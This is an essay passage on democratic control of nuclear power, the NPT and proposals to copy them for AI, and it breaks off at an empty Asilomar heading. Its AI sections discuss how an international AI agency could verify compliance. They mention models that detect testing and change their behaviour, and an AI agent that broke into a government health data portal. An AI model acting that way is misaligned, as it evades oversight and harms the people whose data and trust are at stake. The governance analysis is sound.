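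That November Robert Dahl, who would later argue against guardianship, published a short essay titled *Atomic Energy and the Democratic Process* (Dahl, 1953). He wrote that institutional secrecy had given a few people control over decisions of enormous importance to others. He thought these decisions probably affected more people than those of any old-fashioned authoritarian leader had. *Time* magazine made a similar point about the commissioners while the Commission was still expanding, writing that never "did so many trust so few so blindly". By *Time*'s count, the Commission already had more invested in plant and equipment than General Motors.

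Dahl accepted that a fairly small number of people make most policy in any real democracy. But voters can normally find out what those people have done and listen to somebody who disagrees with them. Under atomic secrecy, the Joint Committee was almost the only outside body that knew enough to object, and its members heard about atomic energy mainly from the Commission.

Dahl also suspected that secrecy wasn't the only problem. In excerpts on the blog Arms Control Wonk, he says that, "secrecy or no", atomic energy seemed to present choices too hard for wide popular understanding and control. This claim is more pessimistic, because a government can release documents but can't make reactor physics easy. Dahl allowed that elite control might be only "a passing adjustment to a novel situation". The later history of nuclear power suggests that he was right about secrecy but somewhat too pessimistic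 about understanding. Most people never learned reactor physics, but once the documents were available, a few outsiders who did could argue on the public's behalf.

Secrecy about weapons has lasted much longer. American nuclear documents take an average of 57 years to become public, according to *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, by the political scientist Sterre van Buuren. By then most of the people who made the decisions are dead. She adds that the United States is the most open of the nuclear states, but that its officials denied accidents and greatly understated the weapons' cost.

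### The President's power to launch

The website The President and the Bomb points out that the 1946 Act covers making nuclear weapons and having custody of them, but not using them, although people often cite it as the legal basis for the President's sole authority to use them. Truman's officials feared that the military might use the bombs prematurely, so the Commission kept almost the whole stockpile. From Eisenhower's presidency onwards, the military held nearly all of it but still couldn't use it without presidential authority. Defenders of the President's sole authority rely on the Constitution rather than the Act, because the Constitution makes the President commander-in-chief. Critics such as Elaine Scarry deny that the Constitution allows one person so much power.

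The usual practical defence is that a committee can't meet if enemy missiles will land within minutes. Van Buuren replies that this applies only to retaliation. American officials estimated in 1985 that after a Soviet attack on Europe, they would have two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first, which is long enough to consult some members of Congress.

She argues that even retaliation needn't be quick, because missile submarines would survive an attack and could fire weeks later. India plans for delayed retaliation. But the elected leaders might be dead by then, leaving unelected officers to decide. A government that wants an elected person to give the order therefore has to let that person give it quickly and almost alone.

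She argues that one-person control follows from a strategy of ensuring prompt retaliation, and that a country could choose a different strategy. Much of the secrecy comes from the same strategy, because a leader who is bluffing about using the weapons can't tell the voters without telling the enemy. Other conflicts with democracy come from the weapons themselves. A nuclear war moves too fast for citizens to withdraw their consent, and it may leave no electorate to hold anyone to account. Foreigners who would suffer from it have no vote.

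If she is right, Congress could require wider agreement for a first strike and still keep the ability to retaliate. Michael Krepon, who founded an arms control think tank and wrote the Arms Control Wonk post, was more doubtful. He thought Congress was unlikely to intervene before or during a severe crisis, for example by banning first use, that doing so might be unhelpful, and that the President's wisdom and temperament mattered most. This may be true of the worst crises, but it is also a strong reason not to rely on one person's temperament when there are two days to spare.

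### Promoting and regulating

Nuclear power raised the more ordinary problem of self-interest. According to *Atomic Energy Acts*, experts in 1946 didn't think of nuclear technology as a threat to public safety and trusted scientists to control it through good engineering. Congress therefore had the Commission both develop atomic energy and write the safety standards. This conflict of interest became more serious in 1954, when a new Atomic Energy Act let private companies own reactors under licence. The Commission now had to persuade companies to build reactors and then decide whether the reactors were safe.

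In 1956 a group of companies asked the Atomic Energy Commission for permission to build an experimental fast breeder reactor near Detroit. The Commission's own committee of safety advisers reported that nobody knew enough to be sure the reactor could run safely there. The Commission granted a construction permit anyway and at first kept the report from the public. Trade unions led by the United Auto Workers sued, and in 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the permit on the ground that the Commission would judge safety again before the reactor could run. In 1966 the reactor's core partly melted, but nobody was hurt.

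All of this could happen in good faith. A commissioner who believed that atomic power would make the country richer had good reason to accept a little uncertainty. But he also had to tell the public how much uncertainty there was, and an honest answer could set back the industry he was trying to create. *Atomic-powered democracy*, a dissertation on American nuclear policy, argues that such institutions detached policy from politics by weakening the links between citizens and their government. The Joint Committee didn't repair those links, because its members also tended to be enthusiastic about nuclear power.

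### The emergency cooling hearings

The dispute that did most to discredit the arrangement was over the emergency cooling of reactors. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown because the materials in it are still decaying. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core before the fuel overheats. The thin zirconium alloy tubes that hold the fuel react with steam when they get hot enough, which releases more heat and makes the tubes brittle. The tubes may then shatter, and if the fuel melts, it might burn through the building that surrounds the reactor.

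Engineers had expected the containment buildings of small early reactors to hold even melted fuel. By the late 1960s companies were ordering reactors so large that nobody could count on this, and safety depended on the emergency cooling. In late 1970 and early 1971 engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model of a reactor with a broken pipe. In test after test, the emergency water rushed out through the break before it could cool the core.

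The tests showed that the computer programs used to predict the water's behaviour were unreliable. They didn't prove that real systems would fail, because the model was much smaller than a reactor and differed from one in several other ways. Two of the Commission's regulatory staff, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, warned internally that the evidence gave no clear basis for licensing. The Commission nevertheless issued interim rules in June 1971 that allowed licensing to continue. The rules required that the zirconium tubes get no hotter than 2,300°F (1,260°C) in an accident, and companies could use approved calculations to show that their reactors would meet this limit.

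The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that academics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had started two years before, attacked the rules in one licensing case after another. The Commission decided to deal with all the objections together in a national hearing, which opened in January 1972. The hearing was supposed to take weeks but lasted until July 1973, with 125 days of testimony and more than 22,000 pages of transcript.

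Two members of the Union, the physicist Henry Kendall and the economist Daniel Ford, did much of the work for a coalition of about sixty citizens' groups. They obtained internal documents and questioned the Commission's witnesses about them. Engineers from Idaho and from the Oak Ridge laboratory then testified that they doubted the calculations and that the Commission had not acted on their concerns. The public learned that many of the people who knew most about emergency cooling disagreed with the policy they worked under.

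The hearings also made the conflict of interest easier to see. The regulatory staff depended on the Commission's reactor development division for their safety research. Its director, Milton Shaw, was responsible for building a new generation of breeder reactors, and he regarded ordinary reactors as a mature technology that industry could look after. Any money he spent on checking the cooling of ordinary reactors reduced what he could spend on the breeder. A more scrupulous director would have faced the same conflict, because both jobs drew on the same budget.

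In December 1973 the Commission adopted stricter rules. It lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), restricted how much of the tubes' metal could oxidise, and required more cautious calculations. The critics thought the rules were still too lax. Later experimental results favoured the industry. From 1978 engineers in Idaho ran tests on a small working reactor, and its fuel stayed cooler than the cautious calculations had predicted.

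The Commission may have been roughly right about whether the systems would work, but in 1971 it didn't have the evidence to know this. Nobody outside could trust its assurances when it also wanted the reactors built. The outsiders were useful even if they overestimated the danger, because they forced the Commission to produce better reasons. They were also experts, and they disagreed with other experts in public. Dahl had worried that ordinary people couldn't control such decisions, but in this case they didn't need to master the physics as long as an expert was free to take their side.

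### Two agencies in place of one

The Commission had begun to reform itself. James Schlesinger, who became its chairman in 1971, told industry leaders that it existed to serve the public interest and that they should fight their own political battles. His successor, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from Shaw's division in 1973, and Shaw resigned. But a new chairman could have reversed these changes, and even with them the Commission still both promoted and regulated atomic energy.

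The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, took over licensing and safety. A separate agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, took over reactor development and the weapons programme. The oil crisis was a major reason for the change, because President Ford's administration and many in Congress wanted one agency to concentrate on new sources of energy. People could therefore vote for the law whether they wanted more nuclear power or less.

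The NRC got an office for its own safety research, so it no longer had to ask the developers for evidence. Its five commissioners serve five-year terms, and at most three can belong to one party. Congress let the President remove a commissioner for the same three causes it had written into the 1946 Act.

Separating regulation from promotion didn't get rid of industry pressure. In 2001 the NRC's staff wanted the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut it down by the end of the year to look for cracks, but then let it run until February 2002. Workers found that acid had eaten a hole as big as a football in the reactor's steel lid, leaving a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had agreed to wait largely to spare the owner expense. This was mild regulatory capture in an agency with no duty to promote nuclear power, though its inspector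 general did publish what had gone wrong.

Many supporters of nuclear power think that the NRC is too strict. People blame the regulator when a reactor it approved has an accident, but not when the smoke from a coal plant kills people because a reactor took too long to license and the plant stayed open, so the agency may easily become too cautious. Congress responded to this complaint in 2024 by passing the ADVANCE Act, with large majorities from both parties. The act required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation wouldn't unnecessarily limit the civilian use of nuclear energy.

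### Whether the President may dismiss a regulator

President Trump went further in an executive order of 23 May 2025, in which he told the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, to reorganise its staff, and to reconsider the assumption that any dose of radiation adds to the risk of cancer. He wanted to roughly quadruple the country's nuclear capacity by 2050. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whose term ran until 2029. Hanson said the President had given no cause and had acted illegally. A White House spokeswoman replied that organisations work better when their leaders pursue the same goals.

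The law seemed to favor Hanson at the time. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court had held that Congress could protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without cause, and other independent agencies relied on that ruling. But in March 2025 Trump had also dismissed both Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission. Their dismissal letters described their service as "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities", according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026).

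The Supreme Court decided the case of one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, on 29 June 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it held by six votes to three that the dismissals were lawful and the protection unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that such officials "exercise the president's power, not their own", and so must answer to him. The 1935 ruling survives only as an exception for agencies that exercise "no part of the executive power". The Common Dreams article *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026) also quotes the dissent of Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who argued that the text and history of the Constitution let Congress limit the causes for removal.

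The NRC issues licences, inspects plants and fines their owners, and it is hard to see how it could do so without exercising executive power. Although the case wasn't about the NRC, its commissioners have probably lost their protection against dismissal. On the day of the ruling, Clark, Cheuk and Farah (2026) reported in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* that critics expected the decision to be useful against the NRC.

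The case for presidential control is stronger than its opponents usually admit. Nobody elects the commissioners, and under the old rule a President elected on a promise to build reactors might have waited years to replace commissioners who disagreed. Voters who dislike how the NRC behaves can vote against the President, who can no longer say the agency is outside his control. He also has a better claim than nuclear engineers do to decide how much risk the country should accept for cheaper or cleaner power.

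But voters judge a President on many issues at once, and very few will vote on a technical question such as the temperature of zirconium. He also has a reason to hurry, because a new reactor brings jobs and a ceremony while he is in office, whereas an accident made more likely by a careless licence will probably happen under a successor, if at all. The Atomic Energy Commission's troubles came from asking the same people to promote reactors and judge their safety. A President who has promised to quadruple nuclear capacity is also a promoter, and if he can dismiss the people who judge safety, the 1974 law has separated the two jobs less than it seemed to.

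The NRC's independence also had a democratic origin, since an elected Congress created the agency and protected its members from dismissal at will, and an earlier President signed the law. The argument is therefore partly about which elected officials should control the experts. In the ADVANCE Act, Congress publicly changed the agency's aims and left the commissioners to apply them to particular reactors. A President who can dismiss a commissioner for any reason can influence a particular licence without changing the law or giving a reason.

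The Supreme Court accepts that independence is sometimes worth protecting. On the same day, it left a governor of the Federal Reserve in office while her case continued, citing the central bank's "unique historical tradition", according to Mint's *US Supreme Court backs Trump's firing of FTC Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter* (2026). The best practical reason to shield a central bank from politicians is that they are tempted to seek low interest rates before an election and leave the inflation to their successors. A similar argument could be made for shielding a reactor regulator, but the NRC lacks the Federal Reserve's historical tradition.

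Courts can still review the NRC's decisions, and citizens' groups can still contest a licence. These checks give outsiders a chance to object, provided that the agency's engineers still feel able to tell them the truth. Trump's order gave the NRC until November 2026 to finish rewriting its rules. Since June, its commissioners have had to work on them knowing that he can probably dismiss anyone who votes against his wishes.

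## Nuclear states, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and plans to copy it for AI

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 settled who would control atomic energy inside the United States, but it couldn't bind other countries such as the Soviet Union. That same year, the American government proposed that an international body control the world's uranium, but the plan failed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, agreed in 1968, lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members to have them. Some people who worry about AI now want a similar treaty or agency for it.

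### A world authority on an American timetable

The State Department published the first version of the plan in March 1946. It became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the panel that wrote it. The panel, which included Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspections alone couldn't keep the peace if every country ran its own nuclear plants. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what its owners intended.

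The panel proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or control the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. Countries could still do less dangerous work under licence. This would make cheating much easier to recognise, because any enrichment plant the Authority didn't run would break the rules, whatever its stated purpose. The panel also wanted to spread the Authority's plants among several countries, so that no government could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its own soil.

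Truman sent the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch kept the Authority but added punishment for countries that broke the rules. He insisted that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, each of which can veto the Council's decisions, should not be able to veto their own punishment. In principle this applied to the United States as well, but at the time the United States, unlike the Soviet Union, could count on most of the votes.

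The order of the steps mattered just as much. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after "an adequate system for control" was in operation. Until then it would keep them and release its secrets in stages, while the Soviet Union let foreigners survey its uranium and gave up building its own bomb. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy any they had within three months. They would work out the controls separately, and the veto would stay.

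Each side had a reasonable objection to the other's plan. If the American plan collapsed halfway, the Soviets would face a United States that had the only bombs and a good map of Soviet mines. The Americans worried that a collapse of the Soviet plan would leave them without bombs or any way to find out whether Stalin was building some. Agreeing that the bomb needed international control did not resolve these objections, because the dispute was about who would hold the weapon until that control was in place.

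In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. That may be right, though Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945 and might well have rejected a fairer plan too. Soviet scientists tested their first bomb in 1949.

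### Two classes of state

By the end of 1964, Britain, France and China had also tested nuclear bombs. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted more countries to follow, and the two rivals wrote most of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Boudreaux and colleagues argue that such a treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other. The NPT took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

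The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That covers the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. These five promise not to help anyone else get the bomb. All other parties promise never to acquire it, and they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments set up in 1957. The treaty doesn't require the five to accept inspections, although they have all voluntarily opened some civilian plants to inspectors.

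In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and countries with the technology agree to share it. Article VI requires all parties to pursue "negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The treaty sets no deadline for the negotiations to succeed.

If the IAEA's inspectors find that a country has broken its agreement, the agency's board can report it to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Any of the five states that the NPT allows to keep their bombs can veto those sanctions. Baruch had wanted to abolish the veto over punishment.

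### What the others agreed to

The NPT has a stronger claim than most institutions to have the consent of the states it binds. No country has to join, and any party can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Buchanan and Keohane's doubts about the consent of undemocratic governments still apply, however.

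India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested a bomb two years later. The treaty would have let China keep its bomb, only because China had built one first, and forbidden India to build its own. Indian diplomats called this discrimination and wanted the nuclear powers to accept matching obligations. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974. It tested weapons in 1998, and Pakistan did the same within weeks.

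India never signed the NPT, so its bomb broke no promise under the treaty. Simmons would leave a harmless eccentric alone, but India was hardly that, because its bomb gave Pakistan a reason to want one. The treaty's parties then weakened their own position in 2008, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of countries that export nuclear goods, agreed to let its members trade with India for civilian purposes. India kept its bombs and still got much of what other countries had received for giving up the bomb, so a country that had kept its side of the bargain for decades could reasonably feel foolish.

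The parties also made it harder to withdraw their consent collectively. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which a majority of the parties could decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, without a vote. Doyle (2013), in *Liberal democracy and nuclear despotism*, regards this as a renewal of the original bargain, and writes that the states without weapons had reason to believe that the nuclear powers would pursue abolition in return. But those states had given up their best means of enforcing the bargain, the threat to let the treaty lapse. They can't easily amend the treaty either, because all five nuclear-weapon states must approve any amendment.

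### The defence of an unequal order

The best argument for the NPT is that countries without the bomb gain from it. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. The treaty is only part of the reason, since bombs are expensive and many countries rely on American protection. But a country considering a bomb usually worries most about its neighbours. Brazil, for example, gains more than the United States does from Argentina not having one. Inspections can reassure such a country that its neighbours aren't building bombs.

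An equal rule, allowing the bomb to every state or to none, would make the world fairer. Allowing it to every state would also make the world much more dangerous. A world without the bomb might be safer, but in 1968 no government knew how to achieve one. The parties therefore had a good reason to accept an unequal rule as better than the available alternatives. This resembles Waldron's argument for supporting whichever just institution is already in place.

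John Rawls went further and defended the weapons themselves. He thought liberal and other decent peoples could safely ban nuclear weapons among themselves, but needed to keep some as long as there were "outlaw states" that might get them. Doyle finds this surprisingly undeveloped for a philosopher so careful about justice inside a state. The argument also fits the treaty poorly. Rawls would allow the weapons to countries with a decent political system, whereas the NPT allows them to any country that had tested one by 1967, including the Soviet Union and Mao's China. A country could also need a deterrent without needing its civilian plants to be exempt from inspection.

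Doyle takes a more promising defence from the political scientist William Walker, who describes the NPT as a managed system of deterrence for some states and of abstinence for the rest. In Walker's account, the other states gave the five nuclear states a temporary trust so that they could gradually lead the world towards abolition. This would justify the inequality much as a guardian's control of a child's money is justified, but only if the five actually act for the other states, as a guardian must act for the child.

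The charge of double standards comes from that condition. In January 2025 the nine nuclear-armed countries had 12,241 warheads, about 90% of them American or Russian, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The nuclear powers can fairly point out that this is far fewer than in the 1980s. But several of them are now modernising or enlarging their arsenals, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian forces, expired in February 2026.

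Some officials reply that Article VI only requires negotiation, and that it links nuclear disarmament to a treaty on general disarmament that nobody expects soon. Doyle cites Michael Quinlan, a former official at the British Ministry of Defence, who accepted that the article doesn't explicitly demand complete nuclear disarmament but noted that the parties unanimously affirmed in 1995 and again in 2000 that they understood it to require this. The International Court of Justice also advised in 1996 that states must bring the negotiations to a conclusion. Doyle adds that a government can't end its duty by ceasing to believe in it. The five may still be right that disarming today would be dangerous, which would excuse them from doing so now, but they would still have to try to make it safer to disarm later.

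### The ban treaty and the 2026 conference

In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It forbids its parties to develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, and it makes no exception for countries that already have them. Its supporters based their case largely on what a nuclear explosion would do to people in other countries, who have no say in the matter. The treaty took effect in 2021, and more than seventy states have joined it.

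The ban removes the NPT's unfair division of states into two classes, but it has weaker consent than the NPT. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations, and a treaty can't bind a country that stays out, even if most governments vote for it. Most of the states that joined had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT. The vote does show that a majority of the world's governments no longer accept the NPT's bargain on the nuclear powers' terms.

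The parties to the NPT review it about every five years and by custom adopt a final document only by consensus. The 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without consensus. In 2015 the United States objected to a plan for a conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The 2026 conference met in New York for four weeks and ended on 22 May, also without agreement.

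The main obstacle was a paragraph saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the American delegation insisted on it. Iran refused to accept it, and complained that the drafters had removed an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites that the IAEA was monitoring. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the text forward. He said that no single state had blocked it, because there had been no consensus in the first place.

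Both sides had a fair complaint. The American delegate said Iran had withheld access from inspectors and enriched uranium to levels with no civilian purpose. Iran's delegate said two countries with nuclear weapons had attacked one without them. These charges can both be true. A country deciding whether to trust inspections will want to know whether accepting them protects it from being bombed.

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that the three consecutive failed conferences each deadlocked over one regional issue, and that a nuclear power blocked agreement in two of them. The failures were therefore not quite a revolt by states without nuclear weapons. The text that the delegates nearly adopted is better evidence of unfairness. During the negotiations they dropped a call for a successor to New START, criticism of growing arsenals, and the principle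 that extending the treaty indefinitely doesn't entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. The American delegate said that his country had been ready to accept what remained.

The treaty's legal duties continue regardless, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said afterwards. She also told the nuclear powers they were wrong to assume that other states would keep their promises if the powers didn't keep theirs. The parties' next chance to agree is in 2031.

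### An atomic energy agency for AI

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested that the most powerful AI might eventually need something like the IAEA. Many others have since made similar proposals. Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that the IAEA was one of the models discussed most often, but most of the studies that examined it also stressed its limits. These researchers doubted that it could enforce its rules, or that inspectors could monitor fast-changing software as they monitor nuclear material. They also noted that governments agree less about the dangers of AI than they did about the bomb after Hiroshima.

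Hatz thinks the comparison is useful even where it fails. It gives people a vocabulary for rivalry between states and a reason not to repeat the Baruch Plan, which looked to the Soviet Union like a way of locking in an American lead. It also shows that serious governments once considered handing a technology to an international body. This is a sensible defence of reading nuclear history, but someone who uses the history this way can't also cite the IAEA's success as evidence that an AI agency would work, because that inference requires the two technologies to be alike in the relevant respects.

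Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, makes one of the most detailed proposals. It relies on the fact that companies train the most capable AI models by running huge numbers of specialised chips for months. Belfield wants each government to review any training run above a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a common figure at the time. An International AI Agency would write shared standards and check that countries kept to them, at first remotely and later by visiting data centres. Like the IAEA, it would also promote the technology and help poorer countries to use it.

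To give countries a reason to take part, Belfield adds a Secure Chips Agreement, his version of the NPT. Countries could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their rules for AI. This could work because very few firms can make these chips. He counts only one to three companies at many steps of the supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the goods the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls.

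But that concentration also makes consent less meaningful. Article IV recognises that a country that gives up the bomb has a right to peaceful nuclear technology, whereas under a chip agreement a few exporting countries would set the conditions for buying chips. A government that signed because it would otherwise have no modern chips would have consented, but with little choice. Belfield also imagines the United States and its allies training the most powerful models in a joint project, and his outline leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase. China could object to this order of steps for the same reason the Soviet Union objected to Baruch's.

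Emery-Xu and colleagues tried to design a fairer arrangement, which Hatz calls "NPT+". It would allow a limited spread of advanced AI, with norms for its use and a system for sharing the benefits. They acknowledge that a club of advanced countries could deepen the division between haves and have-nots, as critics say the nuclear order did. The nuclear case suggests that a promise to share should have a deadline and a means of enforcement, since Article VI has neither.

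### Counting plutonium and testing models

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rated the IAEA's inspection system as strong, adequate, strained or failing on several measures before asking whether it would suit AI. He rated its accountability as strong. He rated its legitimacy as adequate, because nearly every state has accepted the system by treaty in exchange for civilian technology, although great-power politics have made its enforcement uneven.

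Rost rated the IAEA's system as strained on non-domination, an idea he takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. People are free from domination when nobody can interfere in their lives at will and they have some real power to challenge decisions that affect them. Rost thinks the system falls short because the Security Council's permanent members have the weapons they forbid to others and can shield a friendly state from punishment. He also rated it as strained on its ability to correct violations, since a country can withdraw from the NPT and may decline the most intrusive inspections. Rost acknowledges that these are his own judgements, but his ratings for legitimacy and non-domination are reasonably consistent, because states can freely agree to an arrangement that leaves them dominated.

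The treaty form could be copied for AI without much difficulty, since states can consent to limits on any technology, whatever its physics. Some inspection could be copied too. A large data centre uses as much electricity as a town, so it would be hard to hide, and inspectors could visit it and check which chips it contains. Belfield suggests sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, which could respond in time only if they weren't being used for an undeclared training run. An auditor could do this without seeing what anyone was computing.

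The difficulty in copying the treaty for AI is knowing what to count. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for somebody to make a bomb. That figure rests on physics and changes very little from year to year. The amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to what the model can do, and a limit on it goes out of date. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, after four years a company could match a run of 10²⁶ operations with about 1.2 × 10²⁴, roughly an eightieth as much. A limit low enough to cover the smaller run would also cover many harmless projects. Belfield accepts that his scheme would be much less attractive if such improvements were large, or if companies could spread training over many small sites.

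Chips are also harder to find than uranium because they aren't radioactive. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz describes, see a further problem with a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it work. If someone publishes them, other people can run the model without training one. A thief can also copy a model without changing the original, whereas stealing plutonium leaves less of it in the vault.

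Inspectors could test the models instead of counting the chips. Rost objects that a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't prove that it lacks one, especially since some models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. An AI inspector might also have to be about as capable as the system under inspection, whereas a nuclear inspector can detect a trace of enriched uranium without being cleverer than the people who enriched it. Rost warns that an "IAEA for AI" could copy the institution without the measurements that made people trust it.

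Baker, another of the writers in Hatz's review, is more hopeful. He thinks checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking nuclear treaties if governments concentrate on hardware and develop the methods in advance. That seems plausible for a rule against very large secret training runs, but much less plausible for a rule against dangerous models in general. If a treaty banned dangerous models but inspectors checked only for very large secret training runs, it would give people false confidence.

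### Two governments or all of them

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue between their governments on AI, without waiting for a treaty. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that one aim was "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". A similar common interest produced the NPT, when two rivals each preferred that nobody else have nuclear weapons.

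In September the White House announced a "U.S.–China Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, and a channel for the two countries to warn each other about serious incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to the Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said more generally that AI should remain under human control. When the leaders met, their governments had not yet settled the details of the incident channel.

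Two governments don't need anyone else's permission to warn each other through a hotline, and if it prevents a war by misunderstanding, the rest of the world benefits. The experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect little more than that from the planned channel. One of them, Paul Triolo, notes that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on.

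The dialogue would need more authority if it began to decide what everyone else may do. A decision to keep powerful models from "non-state actors" might stop a terrorist, but it might also stop a French company or an Indian university from publishing its own work. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967 and invited other countries to sign it, which left India free to refuse. If two countries control the chips and the leading models, they may be able to impose their terms without other countries' consent.

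Other countries can take part in discussions through the United Nations, but with much less power. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, with 40 members who serve as individuals, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance that is open to all member states. The panel summarises the evidence but may not tell governments what to do. The resolution also limits both bodies to non-military matters, so most of the world's governments can't use them to discuss the military uses of AI that Trump and Xi discussed in Shenzhen.

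China and the United States disagree about how much the UN should do. China calls its talks with Washington an "important pathway" but wants the UN to have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes any "globalist" regulation of AI. Both positions are self-interested, because the United States leads in AI and has the most to lose from shared control, while China would like to limit that lead and has many supporters in the General Assembly. China's argument for including everyone is still a good one.

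Australia has already had reason to want a place in the smaller forum. In 2026 its government said that an AI agent (a program that acts on its own over the internet) made by OpenAI had broken into one of the government's health data portals. Under the arrangement announced in September, the United States might one day have to tell China about such an incident, but it would have no duty to tell Australia. The US and Chinese governments could fix this by promising to warn any country that an incident affects, without giving 191 other states a vote.

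## Recombinant DNA, Asilomar and the Cambridge city council

The American government controlled atomic energy from the start because it had built the bomb in secret. Genetic engineering began in university laboratories, and the biologists inventing it were the first to propose rules for it.

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genes from one organism to the DNA of another, usually so that a bacterium will copy them. Biologists feared that they might create a bacterium that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. They mostly used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, so they also feared that such a bacterium might spread outside the laboratory.

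### The biologists stop work

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, called him to object. Berg consulted other scientists and then postponed the experiment. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) is the fullest account of these years. Fredrickson wasn't a neutral observer, because he directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, from 1975 to 1981.

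By 1973 splicing had become much easier because biologists had an enzyme that cut DNA so that its loose ends stuck to any other DNA cut the same way. Biologists at a conference that summer voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and the Academy gave the job to Berg. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and nine other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking biologists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The second would put genes from tumour viruses and other animal viruses into DNA that could copy itself. The letter's signatories also asked the NIH to set up a committee to write guidelines, and proposed an international meeting. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers'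 Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause.

The signatories had no power to make anyone stop, and needed none because they were only asking. But it still mattered who was on the committee. Stanley Cohen worked on plasmids, the small rings of DNA that can carry genes between bacteria. He learned that no plasmid specialist had attended the planning meeting, and worried that the letter would hold back his field more than others. By one account, he threatened to write a rival letter, and Berg then invited him to sign.

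### Three and a half days at Asilomar

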